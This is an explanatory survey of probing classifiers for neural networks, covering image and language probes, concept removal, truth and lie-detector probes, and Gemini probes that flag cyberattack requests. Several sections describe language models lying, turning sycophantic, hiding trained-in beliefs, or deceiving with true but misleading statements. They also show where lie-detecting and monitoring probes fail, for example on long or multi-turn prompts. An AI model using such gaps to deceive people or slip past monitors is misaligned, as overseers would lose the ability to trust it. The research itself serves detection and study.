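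In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues challenged this practice. Their model, MAE, learns by reconstructing images from which three quarters of the patches are missing. A linear probe on the large version was 73.5 per cent accurate. When the researchers also retrained the last of its 24 blocks, accuracy rose to 81.0 per cent, and fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 84.9 per cent. A rival method, MoCo v3, had a higher linear score than MAE but was less accurate when they retrained one or more blocks of each.

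Part of the explanation is where in the network the representation comes from. MAE trains an encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the pixels, and researchers discard the decoder after training. Lengthening the decoder from one block to eight raised the encoder's linear score from 65.5 to 73.5 but left its fine-tuned score almost unchanged. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that the last layers of such a model specialise in pixels. On this account, a long decoder raises the linear score because the specialised layers are discarded with it. The fine-tuned score barely changes because fine-tuning can undo the specialisation that a short decoder leaves in the encoder.

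"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" describes linear and fine-tuned scores as "largely uncorrelated". This is too strong, because the correlation is about 0.5 across the 19 variants of the large model for which the paper lists both scores. Much of the fine-tuned score of 84.9 per cent comes from the labelled training, since the same network reached 82.5 per cent when trained on the labels from scratch. The fine-tuned score therefore can't be treated as the true value that the linear score missed. The gain from retraining one block may also come partly from the labelled training, though on a smaller scale.

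A fairer test keeps the network frozen and changes only the probe. Models like MAE produce one vector for each patch of the image, and a linear probe usually receives either a single summary vector or the unweighted average of the patch vectors. An attentive probe instead learns which patches to emphasise and passes weighted averages of their vectors to a linear classifier. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares the two on ImageNet, using an attentive probe designed to need few parameters. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

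| Model | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|
| DiT (generates images) | 32.7 | 57.0 |
| MAE, medium size | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| BYOL | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| CAPI | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| CLIP | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| DINOv3, large | 86.6 | 87.1 |

Changing the probe also changes the ranking. MAE overtakes BYOL, CAPI overtakes CLIP, and DINOv3's lead over SigLIP2 shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.1. Models trained on individual patches, without an explicit summary of the whole image, gain the most.

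The improvement comes from learning which patches to emphasize, not from greater size. One attentive probe on MAE scored 70.3 per cent with about 200,000 weights, while the linear probe scored 67.7 per cent with roughly four times as many. The attentive probe did have more information, since it received every patch vector, but a linear probe on the plain average of the same patches scored only 66.7 per cent.

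Practice has changed accordingly, though linear probes are still used. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025), which introduced CAPI, uses an attentive probe because the model learns no single vector for the whole image. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) reports both kinds of score and describes a correction that removes information about a patch's position from the representation. The correction barely changed the linear scores, because a trained probe can learn to ignore that information.

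## Does the network use what a probe can read?

Suppose that a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a linear probe on its fifth layer predicts each word's part of speech with 95 per cent accuracy. This shows that parts of speech are decodable from that layer. It does not show that the network computed them, meaning that its own processing made them easier to predict than they were from the input. Nor does it show that the network uses them, so that changing a word's part of speech in the representation could change how it classifies the review.

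The notation of Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, makes the reason easy to see. The network is a function f that maps an input x to an output ŷ, and f_l(x) is its representation at layer l. The probe is a second function,

g: f_l(x) → ẑ,

which researchers train separately to predict a property z. The probe's score depends on the network only through f_l(x). Someone could fill every layer after l with random weights, and the probe's score would stay the same to the last decimal place, although the verdicts on the reviews would become worthless. The score also doesn't show whether the network worked out z or merely passed on something that was already plain in x.

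The properties a probe can decode may still be the ones a network uses, but the evidence Belinkov reviews is mixed. In one study, the easier a property was to extract, as measured by description length, the more consistent the network's predictions were with it. In another, the features with the highest probe scores were not the ones that mattered most when researchers fine-tuned the network.

### Properties that could not have helped

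One way to test the link is to train a network on a task for which a property is useless, and then probe for that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help the network classify them. They made similar collections in which every subject or every object was singular.

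They trained four kinds of network on each collection and, for comparison, on the same number of ordinary pairs. The simplest network added up the vectors of a sentence's words. The other three were LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions and differed in how they combined their outputs into one vector. The probe was an MLP with 200 hidden units. Its test sentences were split evenly between the two classes, and the words that determined the answer in them did not appear in the training sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising those words. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

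| Network | Tense, ordinary pairs | Tense, past-tense pairs only | Subject number, ordinary pairs | Subject number, singular pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 |

Making the property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Across all three properties, accuracy rose slightly in two of twelve cases.

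Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a large collection of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 75–84 per cent to 60–63 per cent, so training on the inference task had contributed little to the high scores. The remaining accuracy was about the same whether or not tense could have helped with the task, and probes may get some of it from untrained networks too.

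One weakness of these experiments is that training without present-tense verbs gives a network no incentive either to use tense or to discard it. An artificial task avoids this problem by varying the irrelevant feature. The network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe could still detect it well above chance. Detection got worse as the researchers made the network's representation smaller, while task accuracy stayed the same. Irrelevant information may therefore survive partly because a large representation has room for it.

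### Removing a property

The results on tense show that a decodable property can be useless, but they don't show whether a particular trained network uses a given property. Testing this requires changing the representation. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing the property and measuring how much worse the network then performs its original task.

They removed properties with iterative nullspace projection, which uses linear probes to find out what to delete.

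1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the representations.
2. Remove from every representation the part that lies along the classifier's weight vector w.
3. Fit a new classifier to what is left, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

For a single direction, the second step is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

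where h·w is the weighted sum that the classifier computes and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h·w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the step subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The classifier's weighted sum is now zero, as it is for every other representation after this step, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart. Further rounds are necessary because a new classifier can often find the same property along another direction. A property with many classes also takes up many directions in each round.

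Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT and passed the altered vectors to BERT's own word-prediction step. Any large change to a representation could spoil the predictions, so for comparison they also tried removing the same number of random directions. They counted a property as used only if removing it harmed the predictions clearly more than removing random directions did. The table gives their results in per cent. Without any removal, word prediction was 94 per cent accurate, because BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

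| Property | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
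| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, well above the 59 per cent from always guessing the most common answer, but the network predicted words slightly better without this information. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, but removing them had the largest effect on word prediction. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance had an absolute value of about 0.09. This is weak evidence, because with only six properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not pass the usual test of significance. The result for phrase starts is better evidence, since one clear case is enough to show that a decodable property need not matter to the output.

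This applies only to the layer from which the researchers removed the property. They suspected that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did reduce accuracy slightly. In the same setting, the 12 parts of speech mattered most around the third layer and in the last one, although probes could predict them accurately only towards the end of the network. The layer where a probe scores best is therefore not necessarily where the network uses the property.

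Removal also affected some words much more than others. With the words hidden and information about the 12 parts of speech removed from the last layer, accuracy fell from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. In some sentences, BERT now predicted "rotate" where it had predicted "and", and "final" where it had predicted "a".

### When the removal does the damage

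The method's most obvious fault is that it can delete too much. BERT's vectors have 768 activations, so removing 738 directions leaves little intact, even if many of the directions overlap. When the words were hidden, removing grammatical relations reduced word-prediction accuracy from 57 to 4.7 per cent, but so did removing the same number of random directions. By the researchers' own rule, this gives no evidence that BERT used grammatical relations in that setting.

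*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared nullspace projection with two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of the other classes to the average vector of that class. LEACE also removes few directions, and provably deletes all linear information about the property. The table shows word prediction with the words visible, again starting from 94 per cent.

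| Property removed | Nullspace projection | Random removal of the same size | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

Nullspace projection did less harm than random removal for grammatical relations and the 45 tags, so the original finding about the 45 tags did not hold up. The procedure depends partly on chance, and this time it removed 765 directions for those tags instead of 585. The gentler methods removed only 41 and 45 directions for the same two properties, and random removals of that size left accuracy at about 94 per cent. These methods therefore give better evidence that BERT uses both properties, though it seems to use them less than the first experiment suggested. For grammatical relations, the loss shrinks from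 about 85 points to 15 or 7. The 45 tags now matter more than the relations, which reverses the original order. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, but these differences are too large for that to matter much.

Using fewer directions does not help if the probe finds the wrong ones. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear probe can rely on features that merely correlate with a property, even when the property's own features are enough for a perfect score. The proof covers classifiers whose boundary has the widest possible gap to the nearest examples, a type commonly used in nullspace projection.

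For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The sign of the first is the property to remove, and the network's output depends only on the sign of the second.

| Property feature | Task feature | Correct output | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | + | (0, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | − | (0, 0) |
| 3 | −1 | − | (2, −2) |
| −3 | 1 | + | (−2, 2) |

A probe that used only the first number would classify the property perfectly, with the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that gives both numbers equal weight is also always right, and every example is 1.41 from its boundary, so fitting produces this second probe. Removing the direction (1, 1) then sets the first two representations to zero, and the network's outputs for them are no better than chance. Its accuracy falls even though it never used the property, so amnesic probing would lead a researcher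 to conclude wrongly that it did.

The usual controls may not detect this. Removing one random direction from a space with hundreds of dimensions would do almost no harm, so the targeted removal would look specific by comparison. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues also added the property's correct label back to the representation and retrained the last step to see whether accuracy recovered. In the example it would recover completely, because the label separates the two cases that the removal had merged.

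Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained language classifiers. They trained each classifier on examples with only one value of a property, so the property could not help with the task. They then applied nullspace projection using data in which the property correlated with the task. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Repeated removal reduced this classifier to guessing at every nonzero level of correlation. Two tweet classifiers, each choosing between two answers, fell below 60 per cent accuracy.

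Removal can also leave some of the information behind. It stops when linear classifiers can no longer detect the property, but later layers are not linear and may recover it from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

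Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both faults with separate probes, trained on other data. Completeness is 1 if an intervention changes the target property exactly as intended, and selectivity is 1 if it leaves other properties alone. An overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

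They tested interventions on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". The interventions were meant to affect the number of the subject ("boy") but not the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). In the last layer, nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, which gives a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers but moves each vector to the opposite side of their boundaries, so that singular becomes plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, which gives a reliability of 0.83.

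BERT chose the right verb form 98.6 per cent of the time before this swap, and almost always chose the wrong one after it. This is strong evidence that BERT uses the number of the subject. Swapping is also easier to interpret than deleting, because changing "boy" to "boys" gives a possible sentence, while no English sentence has a subject without number. Canby and colleagues point out that this may partly explain the low completeness of removal, since their measuring probes were never trained on vectors from which number had been deleted.

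In layers 1 to 9, non-linear interventions were more reliable than AlterRep, and no method was reliable in every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three scores to two generative language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and introduces a method with perfect completeness. But the scores come from probes, so a method can get a perfect score by changing what the measuring probe reads without changing everything the network relies on.

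An unchanged output is also ambiguous because the network may have a backup. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that it may store the same information twice or have another route to the answer. Removing one copy then leaves the output unchanged, even if the network normally uses that copy.

### What a model can report about its own activations

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe's answer with the network's own answer to the same question. The experiment used OLMo 3, a language model whose developers have published its weights from many stages of training. While the model read nine numbered sentences, the researchers added a vector to its activations at every word of one sentence, without changing the text. The researchers then asked in the prompt which sentence had been altered, and took the digit from 1 to 9 that the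 model rated most probable as its answer. A nine-way linear probe predicted which sentence had been altered from the activations at the end of the prompt.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for the version with 32 billion weights. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector, and the probe used layer 24.

| Stage of training | Layer of the alteration | Linear probe | Model's answer |
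|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released model | 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Released model | 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 |

Early in training, a probe could decode the location of the alteration almost perfectly, but the model's answers were no better than chance. The comparison is not quite even, because the probe learned from 288 labelled examples at a time and the model got none. The model may not yet have been able to parse the question at that stage. That can't be the whole explanation for the released model's errors, since its answers to the same question were much more accurate when the alteration was at layer 0 than at layer 6. Poor answers in one setting therefore don't show that the model is unable to locate alterations in general.

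The probe was already 37.2 per cent accurate before the model had any training, compared with 11.3 per cent for shuffled labels. Attention carries traces of the altered sentence to later words even when the weights are random, so the probe could detect part of what it found without the model having learned to keep track of alterations. Although the released model's answers nearly matched the probe's when the alteration was at layer 0, Rubin and colleagues caution that the model may not have relied on the features the probe found. Nobody had changed those features to see whether the model's answer would change too.

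### When the probe predicts the network's own labels

The gap between decodable and used is smaller in the kind of experiment for which Alain and Bengio designed probes, where the probe predicts the labels that the network was trained on. In Belinkov's notation, z is then the same as y. Because the network's last step is itself a linear classifier on the last layer K, its loss cannot be lower than the best loss that a linear probe can reach there:

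L_network ≥ L*_K.

A probe trained on the network's own task, using the same input as the network's last step, should not do much better than the network on its training examples. The probe's W and b could be copied into that last step, and ordinary training already adjusts those weights to reduce the same loss. For a property such as tense, which researchers chose after training, no such process links the probe's weights to any weights in the network.

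The swap in BERT partly benefits from this. In the last layer, at the position of a missing verb, the subject's number amounts to the choice between "locks" and "lock", and BERT is trained to make choices of this kind. The property's closeness to the network's output is probably part of why the swap is one of the clearest demonstrations of use.

The argument is weaker for earlier layers. A layer of an image classifier might represent both the texture of an animal's fur and the shape of its ears. If a probe recognised cats by the texture while later layers used only the shape, removing the texture would ruin the probe's score without changing the output. A skip connection can also carry information around a layer, as it did in the 128-layer network whose first half went unused. Without skip connections, all the information about the label that reaches the output has to pass through every layer.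 If such a network classifies cats correctly, each layer must contain some information about cats that the output depends on, although the probe may be using different information.

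## Does a probe read the property it is named after?

Researchers name a probe after its labels. A probe trained on statements labelled true or false is called a "truth probe", even if it has learned to recognise something else. Fitting only optimises how well the probe separates the labelled examples, so the probe will use whatever separates them, including topic, wording or source. A confounder is a feature that correlates with the label in the examples but is not the property itself. A random-label control does not reveal confounders, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with the confounder too.

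Suppose a layer has two activations, t and a. Activation t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Activation a is 2 if the two places in a statement are closely associated, as Paris and France are, and −2 if they are not. A researcher trains a truth probe on statements without the word "not". Fitting gives more weight to activation a because it varies more. The resulting probe computes the score t + 2a and labels a statement "true" if the score is positive.

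| Statement | True? | t | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The probe correctly classifies every statement of the kind it was trained on but misclassifies every negated one, even though *t* alone is enough to classify all four statements correctly. Testing the probe on new cities would not expose the problem, because the association between places predicts the answer there too. Training on all four statements would prevent it, because fitting would then set the weight on *a* to zero.

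### Facts with a "not" in them

Something similar happens in real language models. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several topics and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes did well, which suggested that they had found a general representation of truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements, about half of them true, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracies in per cent across three late layers.

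| Probe's training data | Tested on | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements on other topics | Ordinary statements | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Ordinary statements on other topics | Negated statements | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Ordinary statements on all topics, and negated ones on another topic | Negated statements | 53–60 | 57–63 |

Reversing every answer to a yes-or-no question would turn an accuracy of 37 per cent into 63, so the probes' outputs still carried some information about truth. The probes had found a feature that is positively correlated with truth in ordinary statements and negatively correlated with it in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify the feature. Their probes were MLPs with three hidden layers, so the experiment does not show that linear probes would fail equally badly.

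They also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of statements, each made of a statement and its negation, to give the two probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from one half. A truth probe would meet both conditions, but so would a probe that detects the word "not". In two of the three layers, the probes gave ordinary statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04, whether or not they were true. Accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent.

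### When does an internal state count as a belief?

More varied training data would remove some confounders, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it cannot remove them all. Researchers can train a truth probe only on statements they can label without dispute, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. Among the remaining statements, the true ones are usually also commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say in public. A probe for any of these properties would score about as well as a probe for truth. These properties differ from truth mainly where the facts are contested or unknown, and researchers have no reliable labels for those cases to tell the probes apart.

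Their other argument is about belief. A probe can turn a model's activations into accurate probabilities that do not match anything the model treats as likely. Similarly, someone could forecast share prices accurately by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts would depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they would not be his opinions. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for an internal state to represent a property: it must carry information about the property, the system must use it for its task, and it must be able to misrepresent the property.

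Probe accuracy is evidence only about what information a representation contains, so researchers need interventions like those on BERT to test whether the model uses it. Scoring truth probes is also difficult because a model can misrepresent the facts. If it has learned a common misconception, a perfect probe for its beliefs should classify the misconception as true, and a test against the facts would count that as an error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also requires coherence. A state that counts as believing a statement should also count as disbelieving its negation, and degrees of belief should roughly obey the laws of probability. The negation test is a simple check of coherence.

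### The best case for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark give the strongest reply in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They wrote short, uncontroversial statements from fixed templates, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", and trained linear probes on three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish translations. The two sets differ in both topic and sentence pattern, so few confounders could explain this result.

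The training data for those probes included both "larger than" and "smaller than". Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposites generally improved transfer, and their explanation matches the example of Paris and France. In the version with 13 billion weights, true and false comparisons separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", but in the 70-billion version they separated in the same direction. Larger models seem to represent more abstract properties linearly, and training on opposites steers the probe towards those properties.

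A probe trained to detect truth might instead detect how probable the text is. For ordinary statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the statement. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate probable from improbable text with no factual content. These probes distinguished true from false statements well in Spanish translations, where truth and probability are positively correlated, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. The truth probes must therefore have detected more than probability.

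To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, Marks and Tegmark also added it to the model's activations while the model labelled Spanish translations as true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. But a direction for probable text, learned the same way, scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same two measures. A large effect on the model's answers is therefore weaker evidence for a truth direction than it seems. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from common belief with such simple statements.

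Later work found further examples of transfer, as well as limits to it. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts also worked on facts joined by "and" or "or". In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

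Probes trained on any one kind of truth transferred well to the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on a single kind of truth fails to find it. However, the combined probe's training data included sycophantic lies, so its success on them doesn't show whether it would transfer to a new kind of lie. Steering along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it.

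### What else separates lies from honest answers?

Researchers usually get examples of lies for a lie detector by instructing a model to lie, which makes the instruction a confounder. *Rift* (2026) describes a linear probe that transferred between lies about different kinds of facts with an AUROC of 1.0. Every prompt for a lie used the same template, which began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest prompt was a short, direct question. The probe may have detected the template rather than the lying. Transfer across topics cannot rule this out, because the template was the same for every topic.

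von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated lies from instructions more carefully. They had three models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant, which is a broader definition than most people would use. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed the true and the false answers after the same character prompt.

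They also built sets of examples in which truth conflicts with one confounder. To test compliance, they asked for a sum and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. To test likelihood, they first gave examples that rewarded false answers, which made a false answer more probable than a true one. The table gives the AUROCs of five linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

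| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| New data that separate truth from compliance | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

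When both answers had the same prompt, two probes that had looked good did worse than guessing. All the older probes in the table failed the compliance test, and their rankings were nearly backwards. They had largely learned whether an answer was the kind the model was supposed to give.

To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, and labelled the answers by whether they were factually correct. The probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, because the researchers built its training data to separate truth from compliance and likelihood. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because no such characters appeared in training. Other confounders probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the confounder tests but only 0.17 when both answers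 followed the same character prompt.

The wording of a reply can be as misleading as the prompt. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can in fact answer. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. They therefore kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer". For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the directions they had found by having the model play honest and deceptive characters did no better than random directions.

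They then built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Using identical replies controls for their wording but not for the questions, which still differed between the lies and the honest replies.

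The labels may also be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say something false might come to believe it, or might repeat it by habit with no internal sign of falsehood, and neither would be a lie. They trained 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. This filter is partly circular, because confirming a hidden belief is already a way of detecting the lie.

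A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.52, close to guessing, on the models trained to lie. The balanced accuracy of a "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 for the first probe and 0.87 for the second to 0.75 for both. The probes still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold that researchers had set on ordinary requests no longer separated the two well.

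A perfect detector of falsehoods would still miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some language models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false.

### Essays and exam questions

Probes for properties other than truth can have the same problem. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained linear and MLP probes on the representations of seven language models to predict how well people write in a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, with human ratings on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). For comparison, they trained a classifier on just three surface features: essay length, sentence length and word length. The scores measure agreement with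 the human ratings, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large errors count more than small ones.

| Tested on | Probes, average | Surface features |
|---|---|---|
| New essays from the same collections | 0.587 | 0.446 |
| A collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 |

On an unfamiliar collection, the probes' scores fell by about 35 per cent, and they lost most of their lead over the surface features. This may be because a probe could predict the level fairly well from the language or essay topic, without measuring the quality of the writing. Of the 806 Italian essays, 96 per cent were at the lower-middle levels A2 or B1, while 76 per cent of the essays in one English collection were at B2 or above.

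Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan call the result a collapse, which is somewhat too strong. The collections used different rating methods, from panels of examiners to the level of the course the writer attended, so even a perfect probe for proficiency would score lower on a new one. High scores are also harder to reach on a collection with a narrow range of levels, because the same small errors are larger relative to the range. This would also lower the surface classifier's score, which fell by about 25 per cent. Still, the high score on familiar collections is poor evidence of a general representation of proficiency.

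When the property is a difference between two sets of texts, the confounder is almost impossible to avoid. For example, a benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data, and a good result may then reflect memorization. Researchers can look for contamination by training a probe to separate the suspect questions from questions that were not in the training data. If the second set is more recent, the two sets also differ in subject and style. *Excess Separability* notes that classifiers with no access to the model can tell the two sets apart in several popular tests of this kind. One published probe had an AUROC of 0.70 when the sets were split by date. It scored only 0.54 and 0.52 on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where both sets came from the same source.

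*Excess Separability* estimates, for each layer, how accurate a probe could be from surface differences alone, and counts only accuracy above that estimate as a sign of contamination. The probe also has to read the activations before the answer appears, because afterwards they may reflect how well the model can solve the question, and the probe could classify easy questions as memorised.

The correction was large and uncertain. In one comparison, surface differences alone made accuracy vary by 29 points across the layers. The study's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once the calculation included the correction's uncertainty. No test detected contamination, even in models known to be contaminated. The control prevented a false positive, but a negative result from this method cannot yet establish that a model is uncontaminated.

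### Detection and measurement

How much a confounder matters depends on what the probe is for. A detector only needs to predict well on the inputs it will be used on, but a measurement supports a claim that the network represents the named property, so we have to rule out rival explanations for the probe's accuracy. Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they help auditors find bad behaviour, and detecting something merely correlated with lying may be enough for that. The strong hope is that they justify confident claims about what a model believes, which Cooney and colleagues consider far beyond current methods.

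Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether probes measure grammaticality in 25 language models. A probe that does should transfer from one kind of grammatical error to another, and it should fail to predict properties that often go with good grammar, such as plausibility or truth. They also probed the activations just before the error in sentences such as "These dogs likes to jump". Before "likes" there is no error to detect, and the probes there scored within three percentage points of probes with shuffled labels. The probes transferred broadly between kinds of error, though less well between languages, and the rival properties could not fully explain how the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

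*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind with probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. According to the paper, the findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input as well. The table compares the probes' error rates, in per cent, with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same requests.

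| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Flagged harmless coding requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The linear probe averages its score over every token, so a short attack in a long prompt barely changes the average. If 100 tokens score 10 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still about −1. Kramár and colleagues selected a nonlinear probe that computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest.

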